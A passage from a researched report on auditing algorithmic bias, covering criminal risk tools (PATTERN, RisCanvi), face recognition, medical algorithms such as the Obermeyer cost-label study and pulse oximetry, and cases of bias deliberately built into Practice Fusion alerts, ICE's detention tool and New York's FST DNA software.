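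The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) recounts that in January 2021 reviewers found discrepancies in how PATTERN's developers had coded, scored and defined some items. The Bureau corrected typing errors on its forms but kept the old weights while officials discussed how to recalculate them. A report from the National Institute of Justice (2021) describes how consultants and Bureau researchers corrected the data and built version 1.3, which the department adopted in April 2022. NPR reported in January 2022 that about 14,000 people in federal prisons had ended up in the wrong risk category.

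These were ordinary errors of calculation, and fixing them did not remove the racial differences. For the 2024 review, the consultants calculated scores for 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019 and followed them for three years. They counted any new arrest, apart from most traffic offences, and any return to federal custody. These are the results for men on the general scale:

| | New arrest or return | False positive rate | False negative rate | Compared with white men with the same score |
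|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43% | 19% | 37% | – |
| Black | 50% | 41% | 23% | 6.6 points less likely to reoffend |
| Hispanic | 42% | 23% | 39% | 4.3 points less likely |
| Asian | 28% | 12% | 37% | 9.3 points less likely |
| Native American | 72% | 41% | 25% | 12.5 points more likely |

The last column makes PATTERN a stronger case of bias than COMPAS. Unequal base rates can explain why false positive rates differ, but they do not require the same score to correspond to different reoffending rates in different groups. PATTERN overpredicts reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian men relative to white men, and underpredicts it for Native American men. The results for women are similar, though the figure for Asian women is based on only 96 people. The overprediction for Black men and women has grown since the previous review.

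The violent scale has the opposite error. Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men with the same score to be arrested for a violent offence. Lowering every score for Black men would therefore improve the other scale but make the violent scale less accurate.

Of the 7,373 Black men in the study who stayed out of trouble for three years, 2,994 were false positives, with a medium or high general score. Under the present rules, such a score would make a man ineligible for the extra five days. No one in the study lost any days, because they had all left prison before the tool came into use.

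The department has moved the boundaries between risk levels, which reduced the effect on racial groups without changing what a given score means. In September 2023 the Bureau announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to identify which former prisoners were reconvicted, so that a future version might predict convictions instead of arrests. The National Institute of Justice called the unequal predictions its leading concern about the tool and said the problem had no simple solution.

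### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Catalonia has used a tool called RisCanvi in its prisons since 2009. It is a logistic regression with 43 features. Twenty of them cannot change, such as age at first offence, and the other 23 can, such as level of education. Social workers, psychologists and lawyers in the prisons use its low, medium or high rating in assessments that judges consider when deciding on parole.

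RisCanvi predicts whether a released prisoner will receive a new prison sentence and start serving it within five years, which is a stricter criterion than arrest. This outcome is hard to determine from the files, because courts are slow and some people return to prison for a crime they committed before their first sentence. Staff used to work it out by hand, so there were few cases to train the tool on. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, turned the legal rules into a program that labels each release. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of its labels and explained the errors, and the two groups repeated this until the labels agreed. The program labelled 17,542 releases from 2010 to 2019, about 17 times as many as RisCanvi had been trained on.

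Singh and Castillo then built alternative models from data on earlier releases and tested them on the 1,881 people released in 2019, of whom 29% returned to prison. One model used CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, which an outside auditor had chosen. Another was a simple points score with whole-number weights, designed so that progress in rehabilitation can never raise a person's predicted risk. Finally, they searched for points scores that were nearly as accurate but had more equal error rates by age, sex and nationality. They kept 78 of these and gave each prisoner the lowest risk that any of them predicted.

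| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Largest gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi in use | 71.5% | 55.3% | 5.2% | 84.3% | 7.5 points |
| CatBoost | 63.6% | 70.7% | 46.6% | 12.1% | 11.4 points |
| New points score | 64.6% | 70.0% | 43.0% | 17.0% | 2.5 points |
| Lowest of 78 scores | 71.2% | 70.6% | 27.8% | 31.1% | 0.5 points |

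The deployed model missed 84% of the people who returned to prison, or about 460 of 545. Its accuracy of 71.5% is almost the same as a developer would get by predicting that nobody will return. Balanced accuracy shows this problem because it averages the success rates for people who return and people who don't, so a coin toss scores 50%.

The alternatives have drawbacks. RisCanvi wrongly flagged about 70 people who did not return, while the lowest-risk rule wrongly flagged about 370. Balanced accuracy gives both success rates equal weight, which a prison service might reasonably reject. Some of the reduction in missed cases may come from the models' thresholds rather than from better ranking of prisoners, and lowering RisCanvi's threshold could reduce its misses too.

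The gap of 0.5 points is probably partly luck, since the same rule had a gap of 14.2 points on the training data. Women made up under 4% of releases, so the test group probably included about 70 of them. A different result for one woman would move their false positive rate by two points or more. For 2015 to 2018, the training data included only people who had returned to prison, because the five years had not yet passed for the others. As a result, about 55% of the training cases were people who returned, compared with 29% in the test. Models trained on such data tend to predict too many returns, and choosing the lowest of 78 scores partly offsets that.

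### A developer's freedom to choose

The tools in the top and bottom rows of that table are about equally accurate. One misses most of the people who return to prison but rarely flags anyone else, while the other misses fewer than a third and wrongly flags more than a quarter of those who do not return. A developer who reported only accuracy could defend either tool. As with any choice of threshold, one cannot determine from the data which is right.

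The three new models have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but the largest gap in each model's false positive rates ranges from 0.5 to 11.4 percentage points. Even allowing for chance, a developer who chose CatBoost could not say that accuracy required its wider gap. Accuracy did not require a complex model either, since the points score, which anyone can add up, did about as well.

On the other hand, two of the 78 models picked at random gave the same answer about a prisoner 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of prisoners, although their weights differed a great deal. Their decisions were less arbitrary than those of the medical networks, where up to half of the diagnoses depended on which copy of the network was used. Singh and Castillo suspect that their extra requirements, such as rewarding rehabilitation, left less room for disagreement.

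The classification of about 30% of prisoners depended on which model was used. A developer who wanted to be severe could choose the highest of the 78 scores for each of them, and every score would still come from a respectable model. Singh and Castillo tested this and found lower balanced accuracy, so an auditor with the data could notice it. They defend choosing the lowest score instead, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the accused, but acknowledge that this leaves more people who will reoffend unflagged. An outsider who saw only the final ratings could not tell that anyone had made a choice. Singh and Castillo could test this because the justice department helped them and let them use its records.

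### Face recognition

Police identify people with face recognition software, which is a neural network trained on photographs. A false positive is a match with the wrong person. In December 2025 the UK Home Office published tests by the National Physical Laboratory of the software that searches police custody photographs. When the threshold for a match was low, the software wrongly returned a candidate for 0.04% of white subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects who were not in the database. The rate was 0.4% for Black men and 9.9% for Black women. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but also finds fewer of the people police are looking for.

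Tests of face recognition systems, unlike most audits of risk scores, have a reliable answer to check against, because the testers know who is in each photograph. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms made far more false matches for East Asian faces than for white ones, while some developed in China did not. This suggests that the training photographs contribute to the difference, though the developers did not disclose them.

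Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, at his home in January 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera with his old driving licence photograph, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent about 30 hours in custody before prosecutors dropped the case. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would no longer arrest people based on face recognition results alone. Police might not have arrested Williams if the software had been more accurate or if a detective had checked where he was on the day of the theft.

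### When arrest is the only measure of crime

Unlike audits of face recognition, which can check results against a known face, the audits of COMPAS and PATTERN had no certain record of who had committed another crime. ProPublica counted people as false positives if they had a high score and no recorded arrest, whether or not they had committed a crime. A hypothetical example using the corrected COMPAS figures shows how much this could matter.

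Suppose half of the Black defendants and half of the white defendants in Broward actually reoffended. The arrest rates of 43% and 30% would then mean that police caught 86% of the Black reoffenders and 60% of the white ones. Suppose also that reoffenders who escaped arrest had the same mix of scores as those who were arrested.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, measured by arrests | 45% | 23% |
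| False positive rate, measured by crimes | 41% | 12% |
| Flagged people with a new arrest | 55% | 49% |
| Flagged people who committed a new crime | 64% | 81% |

In this example, ProPublica's audit understates the gap in false positive rates. The example is more damaging to Northpointe's defence, because a medium or high score means slightly more risk for a Black defendant than for a white one when risk is measured by arrests, but much less when it is measured by crimes. Both versions fit the public records equally well, as does one in which arrests are an accurate guide and the groups offend at different rates.

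The estimate of PATTERN's overprediction has the same weakness. If police are more likely to arrest Black former prisoners than white ones for the same conduct, the true overprediction is larger than 6.6 points, and some of the apparent underprediction of violence may be due to errors in the records. The National Institute of Justice accepts that it is often difficult or impossible to tell whether a group difference in the data is real. Using convictions instead of arrests would exclude people whom the police arrested without good reason, but it would still miss crimes that nobody reported or solved, as do the prison sentences used for RisCanvi.

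A score can affect the record that auditors later use to test it. The vendor's guide to COMPAS, which Larson and colleagues quote, says that supervision agencies take more interest in people with medium and high scores. Suppose two people on probation both use drugs, and the one with the higher score must take a weekly drug test. He is more likely to be caught, and if only he is, an auditor checking their records will conclude that the score was right about both.

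## Audits of algorithms used in medicine

Auditors of medical algorithms can sometimes check a score against direct measurements of health, such as blood tests. Auditors of court risk scores usually have weaker evidence, because they mostly have to treat arrests as if they were crimes. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) used health measurements to audit a commercial model that US health systems and insurers use to choose patients for extra care.

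### A model that predicted spending

The model is used to find patients with complex health needs who might benefit from a care management programme, not to make diagnoses. The programme offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients who scored in the top 3% and prompted doctors to consider enrolling the others in the top 45%. The developer trained the model on insurance claims. Its inputs were a year of diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, plus basic facts such as age, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

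ProPublica had to audit COMPAS without its formula, but Obermeyer and colleagues knew what the algorithm they studied had been trained to predict. They also had its inputs, its scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. They contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis.

The model predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. These counts include only illnesses that doctors had diagnosed, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white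 patients.

The explanation is that hospitals and insurers spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of cover cannot be the reason. The researchers suggest several others, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients, but their data could not separate these. Whatever the reasons, cost was a poor proxy for need. Even with correct billing data, an accurate prediction of cost will rank a Black patient below a white patient who is equally ill.

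### What a different label achieved

The study's most quoted figure, that a fairer rule would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. They used the illnesses patients actually had that year, which a working model would have to predict, and no model in the study came close to 46.5%.

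Retraining gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three new models, which differed only in their labels, on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
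| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that switched its label from total cost to chronic illness would nearly double the Black share of the top group. The patients it selected would account for less of its total spending but almost as much of its avoidable spending, which is spending on the emergency visits and hospital stays that care management programmes mainly try to prevent. The switch would therefore cost the hospital little, even by its own financial standard.

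The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its national data, which covered 3,695,943 people. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers proposed a label that combined health with cost. Using it with the same model inputs and training process cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

### Use of the model since 2019

The study did not name the product, but Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, which Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group, sells to hospitals. New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that the product was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed that the model predicted cost well, "which is what it was designed to do". According to a news story in the AI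 Incident Database, Optum also called their conclusion "misleading" because doctors are meant to consider much else besides the cost score. The cost predictions were accurate, but that does not justify a hospital using them to measure need.

The practice continued after one product was corrected. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, and that many algorithms that predict cost were being sold as predictors of "health risks" or "health needs". He did not name the algorithms, and he co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms.

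In a survey by the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators, four health insurers listed models that predict excess costs among their tools for managing the use and quality of care. The survey does not establish whether insurers use those models to decide who gets help, and predicting cost is reasonable for setting premiums. One insurer said it had not historically checked its models' performance across groups.

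Milliman, an actuarial firm, tested its own MARA risk scores in 2020 with measures similar to those of Obermeyer and colleagues and reported no racial bias. MARA does not use past costs as an input. An outside audit would be more convincing, and it need not require many patient records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes how AEquity, the Mount Sinai tool, identified the biased cost label using the records of 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available.

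### Oxygen readings that run too high

Sometimes the faulty measurement comes from a device. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger to estimate how much of the blood's haemoglobin is carrying oxygen. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, and the estimate tends to be too high in people with darker skin. Many learned models use oximeter readings as inputs.

In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken from the same patients at about the same time. When the oximeter showed an oxygen saturation of 92% to 96%, which would reassure most doctors, the true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from white patients. In *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (2023), Ashraf Fawzy and colleagues found that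 oximeters overestimated saturation by an average of only 0.93 percentage points more in Black patients than in white patients, but even a small average difference can cause many more cases of dangerously low oxygen to be missed. Both studies used race as a rough stand-in for skin colour.

An oximeter error can distort even a score calculated by fixed rules. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score to spot patients who are getting worse. It normally adds three points for an oxygen reading of 91% or less and one point for 94% or 95%. If a patient's true level is 91% and the oximeter shows 94%, the patient gets two points fewer and may wait longer for a doctor.

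A model learns from past patients what an oximeter reading of 94% usually meant. If most of those patients had light skin, it will underestimate the danger for a patient with dark skin. It could learn to correct for this, but only with information about skin colour or something related to it, and an outcome that does not depend on the oximeter. A label such as "oxygen below 90%", taken from the same device, would contain the same error. The 2026 review *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* warns that such errors are already in the health records that developers use to build models.

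The FDA first warned about the accuracy of pulse oximeters in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2025 it published draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which would replace guidance from 2013. According to MedPath, the draft recommends that manufacturers enrol at least 150 people in their clinical studies, at least a quarter of them with darker skin. It covers medical devices but not the oximeters that shops sell for general wellness. In April 2026 the agency's website still marked the draft as not for implementation, and even the final version would not bind manufacturers.

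Manufacturers have brought out new sensors. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports an accuracy of 1.6% across diverse skin tones for one of them. This figure is a root mean square error, which can hide a gap between groups. For example, if the error were 1.0 points for three quarters of the people in a test and 2.7 points for the quarter with the darkest skin, the overall figure would still be 1.6. Buyers therefore need separate figures for each group. Better sensors also do not correct the readings already in hospital archives, and a model trained on those readings may give wrong results for patients when a ward changes its equipment.

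### Skin disease on darker skin

In *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (2022), Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues tested algorithms on 656 photographs of skin lesions from Stanford's clinics. The set included similar numbers of images of light, medium and dark skin, and the researchers matched light-skinned and dark-skinned patients on factors such as age and type of diagnosis. The algorithms did worse on dark skin, and so did dermatologists, whose opinions often serve as labels. The researchers avoided relying on such opinions by using diagnoses that a laboratory had confirmed from tissue samples.

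They tested three networks on how well they separated cancerous from harmless lesions, using the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing.

| Network | Earlier test sets | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.93–0.94 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| DeepDerm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| HAM10000 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

All three networks did worse on dark skin, where DeepDerm did no better than guessing. But for each network, performance dropped more between the earlier tests and Stanford's light-skinned patients than between Stanford's light-skinned and dark-skinned patients. The Stanford set was a hard test overall because it contained many uncommon diseases and only lesions that had worried a doctor enough to take a sample. The gap between light and dark skin closed when the researchers trained the networks further on some of the Stanford photographs, which suggests that the cause was a shortage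 of suitable training images rather than anything in dark skin that a network cannot learn.

Newer products have been harder to assess on dark skin because melanoma is rare there. In January 2024 the FDA authorized DermaSensor, a handheld device that uses reflected light and a learned model to help family doctors decide which lesions to refer. In the main study it flagged about 96% of skin cancers, but also about four fifths of harmless lesions. The FDA required the company to do more testing after launch, including in groups that had contributed few melanomas to the earlier studies. If a study contains only 20 melanomas on dark skin, one missed case lowers the measured detection rate by five percentage points.

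### Tools already in hospitals

Hospitals often use predictive models without checking them for bias. Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used such models. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a regression trained on past records to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that hundreds of US hospitals had the model before anyone independent evaluated it. Researchers who checked 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time has no way to notice these error rates. The figures are averages for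 all patients, so they show that the model performed poorly but are not evidence that it was unfair.

Some audits compare patient groups. In *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm in Interpreting Negative Screening Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Studies* (2024), Derek Nguyen and colleagues ran a commercial program on three-dimensional mammograms from 4,855 women with negative results. The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for white women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women as for white women. Since none of the mammograms showed cancer, the study could not test whether the program also missed more tumours in one group than in another.

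*Comparing the performance of screening surveys versus predictive models* (2024) tested ways to identify emergency patients who need social support. The models' performance differed between racial and ethnic groups mainly in false negative rates, meaning that they missed patients who needed support more often in some groups than in others. Models that included patients' answers to screening questions had the same problem.

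Results like these are hard to combine. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) notes that researchers have no agreed numerical method for routinely checking deployed models. In *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, Runquist (2026) finds that the evidence is most extensive on bias against Black patients and has gaps for other groups.

### The patients nobody tested

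To calculate a false negative rate, an auditor has to know which of the unflagged patients were ill. Hospitals usually send flagged patients for tests and let the others go home. Some of the ill patients who were sent home later return and get a diagnosis, but the records count the rest as healthy.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and diagnosed | 80 | 60 |
| Missed, but diagnosed later | 15 | 10 |
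| Missed and never diagnosed | 5 | 30 |
| False negative rate according to the records | 16% | 14% |
| True false negative rate | 20% | 40% |

An auditor would conclude that the tool worked slightly better for group B, although it missed twice as many of that group's sick patients. The auditor would be wrong because group B's patients are less likely to get a diagnosis after the tool misses them.

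Researchers can measure this problem only where people have been tested regardless of whether they seemed ill. UK Biobank, a long-running British health study, took blood from all its volunteers when they joined between 2006 and 2010. *The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) compared blood results from 186,449 of these volunteers with their medical records. Of the people whose blood values were in the range for diabetes, 19% had no record of the condition. The figure was 32% for chronic kidney disease and 62% for anaemia.

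They then trained models to choose which people without a diagnosis should have a blood test, and tested the 10% with the highest scores. Boosted-tree models trained on recorded diagnoses found 23% to 29% fewer people with abnormal values than the same models trained on the blood results. A model trained on diagnoses partly learns who sees doctors often. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) gives the example of a stroke model that relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injuries, which are signs of frequent medical care rather than of stroke.

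Evaluating models against later diagnoses can favour the wrong one. Among the boosted-tree models for anaemia, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at identifying people whose blood already showed anaemia.

Bias in diagnosis can run in an unexpected direction. Doctors recorded anaemia within five years 14 percentage points more often in non-white participants than in white ones, and also more often in the most deprived fifth of participants than in the least deprived. For diabetes, the simple comparisons showed no significant differences, but after adjusting for other characteristics, Jeong and colleagues found slower recognition in non-white participants. An auditor who assumed that minorities always go undiagnosed would correct the anaemia data in the wrong direction.

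These percentages overstate how many illnesses doctors missed, because a single abnormal blood value is not a diagnosis. The study retested people with low haemoglobin a few years later, and only 26% of those who still had no record of anaemia remained in the anaemia range. The results nevertheless matter for the repaired spending model, because its new label depends partly on recorded chronic illnesses. Patients with unrecorded illnesses will still get scores that are too low.

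### From unequal errors to harm

An unequal error rate harms a patient only if an error changes a decision and that decision makes the patient worse off. Few audits follow patients through to the decision and its outcome. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, 19.2% of the patients who entered the care-management programme were Black. If the hospital had chosen the same number of patients by predicted chronic illness, 29.2% would have been Black. The data include roughly 1,300 enrolments, so the difference is about 130 places.

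The study did not measure what happened to the patients who missed out, which depends on how much the programme helps. The researchers describe such programmes as widely considered effective, but trial evidence is less encouraging. In *Health Care Hotspotting* (2020), Amy Finkelstein and colleagues randomly assigned 800 frequent hospital patients in Camden, New Jersey, to intensive support or ordinary care. Within six months, 62.3% of those with support and 61.7% of the others were back in hospital. The Camden programme served people with unusually complex medical and social problems, so other programmes may do better. Losing a place is unfair in any case, but nobody has shown how much it harmed patients' health.

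Fawzy and colleagues studied oximeter readings from patients hospitalized with COVID-19, for whom a low oxygen level was a reason to start certain treatments. The odds that a falsely high reading hid the need for treatment were 1.65 times as high for Black patients as for white patients. Patients whose need was hidden got treatment later, and their odds of returning to hospital after discharge were 2.4 times as high, whatever their race. They were not more likely to die in hospital. The study was observational, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the result. The faulty readings went to doctors, not to a model, but a model that used the same readings to decide which patients need attention could cause the same delay. An auditor would find the problem only by comparing the readings with blood samples, which doctors take mainly from patients they already consider seriously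 ill.

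## Documented cases of bias built in by developers and operators

Audits rarely reveal intent, but in a few cases prosecutors, researchers or defence lawyers have obtained the contracts, settings or source code and traced a bias to a particular decision. Most of these cases involve hand-written rules or fixed formulas. Some of the decisions were hidden, while others appeared openly in published formulas and legal agreements.

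### Opioid alerts in medical records software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, supplied electronic records software to tens of thousands of US doctors' offices. According to the law firm Covington, the software was free to doctors, and the company earned part of its income by writing alerts for drug makers. These alerts, messages that appear while a doctor is working on a patient's record, followed hand-written rules.

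In 2016 the company introduced an alert that prompted doctors to rate a patient's pain. If the rating was above a certain level, the alert offered a menu of treatments that included "Opioid Therapy". The U.S. Department of Justice said in a court filing that the alert suggested opioids without addressing whether each option was medically appropriate.

An opioid manufacturer had paid Practice Fusion nearly $1 million for the alert. The manufacturer's marketing department provided the money and helped design the alert, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion had promoted the alert to the manufacturer as a good investment because it would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, which release the drug over many hours. The court papers called the manufacturer "Pharma Co. X", but according to a separate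 Department of Justice filing, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, paid Practice Fusion kickbacks to influence prescribing.

Doctors who saw the menu did not know who had paid for it. A federal investigation made the deal public in January 2020. *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that the alert had gone off about 230 million times by then. The manufacturer had therefore paid less than half a cent per alert. Filter, a magazine about drug policy, reports that in 2016 alone the alert reached 97,000 healthcare providers during 21 million patient visits.

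Providers who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not, according to ICD10monitor's *EHR vendor Settles Landmark Case Alleging Acceptance of Kickbacks from Pharma Company*. The manufacturer wanted more prescriptions, but this comparison is weak evidence of the alerts' effect, because a doctor with many patients in severe pain would see the alert more often and would probably prescribe more opioids anyway.

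Practice Fusion admitted the kickback scheme and agreed to pay $145 million, about $26 million of it for the criminal case. The rest settled civil claims, including allegations that the company had misled the body that certified its software and had taken money from drug companies for 13 other alerts. No court ruled on those allegations.

The alert favoured a product and did not single out any group of patients. It was biased in the statistical sense, because it pushed treatment in one direction for every patient whose doctor used the software. The effect could also outlast the alert, since a model trained on these offices' records would learn from the extra prescriptions as if they reflected ordinary medical judgement. A prescription does not record the menu that prompted it.

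### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains people while the government decides whether to deport them. This detention is civil, meaning that detainees are not serving a sentence or awaiting a criminal trial. It is meant to prevent them from absconding or endangering others. An ICE officer first decides whether to detain someone, and many detainees can later ask an immigration judge to release them on bond.

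Since 2012, software called the Risk Classification Assessment has given officers a recommendation. It assigns points to facts such as criminal offences, converts the totals into levels of flight risk and danger, and uses those levels to determine its recommendation. Officials chose the points and the rules, so the tool is not a learned model. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the scoring method for the first time, after records requests and a federal lawsuit.

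Documents show that officials had been adjusting the tool for years. Supervisors often overrode its recommendations, so the agency changed the points for some offences and the thresholds between risk levels to reduce overrides. Some characteristics moved from low to moderate danger as a result. A model trained on supervisors' past decisions would probably have shifted in the same direction without anyone editing it, because it would have learned to predict those decisions rather than who absconds.

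The largest change came on June 5, 2017, when ICE removed the tool's option to recommend release. The tool could then only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor, and ICE also altered it to make referrals two thirds less often. Afterwards it recommended detention in more than nine of ten cases.

ICE did not announce that it had removed the release option from its risk assessment software. Reuters revealed the change in 2018. In Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, an agency spokesperson confirmed the removal but said the tool could still make recommendations about bond or leave the decision to an officer. The claim about bond is contradicted by agency records, which show that ICE had removed that option in 2015, according to The Intercept.

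*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) measures the effect using regression discontinuity in time. This method estimates the trends in release rates before and after the software changed on June 5, then measures the gap between them at that date. Release rates might have been falling anyway under a new president who wanted more detention, but a shift in attitudes should have changed them gradually, while the software change should have changed them suddenly. People whom ICE arrested shortly before June 5 should have been much like those it arrested shortly after, so differences between them would not easily explain a sudden gap.

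The share of decisions that led to release, with or without bond, fell from about 10% to about 5%. The tool was now recommending detention for many more people, but officers departed from those recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered a release.

*Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* reports that officers began to depart from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software change made the new practice formal. Hausman's estimate covers only the further drop in June. His method also cannot separate the effect of the software change from that of anything else that happened on the same day, such as an instruction to staff, and ICE had changed the flight-risk scores as well as the recommendations. The data contain no demographic information, so he could not examine whether the change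 affected some nationalities or races more than others.

Two civil rights and legal aid groups sued ICE in New York in 2020. They calculated from the agency's records that the tool had recommended detention without bond for 53% of low-risk people between 2013 and 2017, and for 97% between June 2017 and September 2019. According to their lawsuit, immigration judges later granted bond to about 40% of the people the New York office had detained. The judges decided weeks or months later, with more information, so this does not prove that every detention was a mistake, but it suggests that the tool was no longer separating people who needed to be detained from those who did not. A federal judge granted a preliminary injunction against the no-release policy in 2020.

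Officials made the 2017 change on purpose. An elected government may decide to detain more people, and it could have done so by public order. The objection is that ICE put the decision inside a tool that was supposed to assess each person's risk. The tool recommended detention even for people it rated low risk, and ICE did not tell detainees their risk ratings.

### An undisclosed rule in DNA software

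The intentions behind New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) are much less clear. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, which runs its DNA laboratory, developed FST to interpret samples that contain DNA from two or three people. FST is a statistical formula, not a model trained on past cases, although the laboratory used more than 2,000 test samples to measure some of the rates in it. The formula produces a likelihood ratio:

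LR = P(evidence if the suspect contributed) / P(evidence if an unknown person did instead)

A ratio above 1 supports the prosecution, and one below 1 supports the defence. FST calculates a ratio at each of 15 places in the DNA, called loci, and multiplies the results. At each locus, people carry different versions of the DNA, called alleles, some of which are common and some rare.

FST contains a rule that removes a locus from the calculation. Buckleton and Curran (2020), in *Clarification of the facts around locus dropping in the FST software*, explain that this happens when the frequencies of all the alleles found at the locus add up to more than 0.97 in any of the four populations FST uses. In such a case, nearly every allele in that population is one of those in the sample, so the locus may say little about who left it. But it can still count for or against a suspect. Two invented cases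 show the possible effect, using the laboratory's own labels for the strength of evidence:

| Ratio from the other 14 loci | Ratio at the removed locus | Result with the locus | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.2 | 40 (moderate support) | 200 (strong support) |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 (very strong support) | 200 (strong support) |

The rule hides evidence that would have helped the defendant in the first case and the prosecution in the second.

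In *People v Burrus*, a Brooklyn murder case, Judge Danny Chun (2023) summarized testimony about how this rule came about from Craig O'Connor, an assistant director at the laboratory. FST went into use on April 7, 2011. The next day it produced a negative likelihood ratio, which is mathematically impossible, and the laboratory took the program offline. A programmer making unrelated changes had accidentally deleted a few words of code. The laboratory restored the code, and Adele Mitchell, one of the scientists in charge of FST, added the 0.97 rule to prevent another negative result. Staff then reran some earlier samples and tested the program on 1,246 people who had not contributed to the samples. John Buckleton, a forensic scientist who testified for the prosecution, doubted that the rule was necessary because he thought the other repairs had already solved the problem.

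The laboratory did not report the new rule to the state commission that had approved FST. In 2017 another assistant director, Eugene Lien, stated under oath that the laboratory did not need to report the change because it had not affected the program's methodology. The laboratory's published description of FST did not mention the rule either. Mitchell told Buckleton that a passage about it had been lost during editing, and Buckleton found this plausible. FST also did not notify analysts when it removed a locus.

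The laboratory had for years refused defence lawyers' requests to see the source code. In July 2016 a federal judge, Valerie Caproni, ruled in *U.S. v. Johnson* that the code was relevant, and defence experts examined it under a protective order, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. The experts found the rule in the code. Caproni lifted the order in 2017 at the request of ProPublica, the newsroom that had audited COMPAS. The laboratory did not oppose the release and continued to defend the science behind the program, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*. By then the laboratory had used FST in about 1,350 criminal cases.

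Once the code was public, outsiders could run FST with the rule on and off. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues did this with the laboratory's own test samples in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*. The rule removed at least one locus in 104 of 439 samples. They then compared 40 of the affected samples with 700 people who had not contributed to them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. The rule tended to raise the likelihood ratios for these non-contributors and lower them for people who had contributed, as would be expected when information is discarded.

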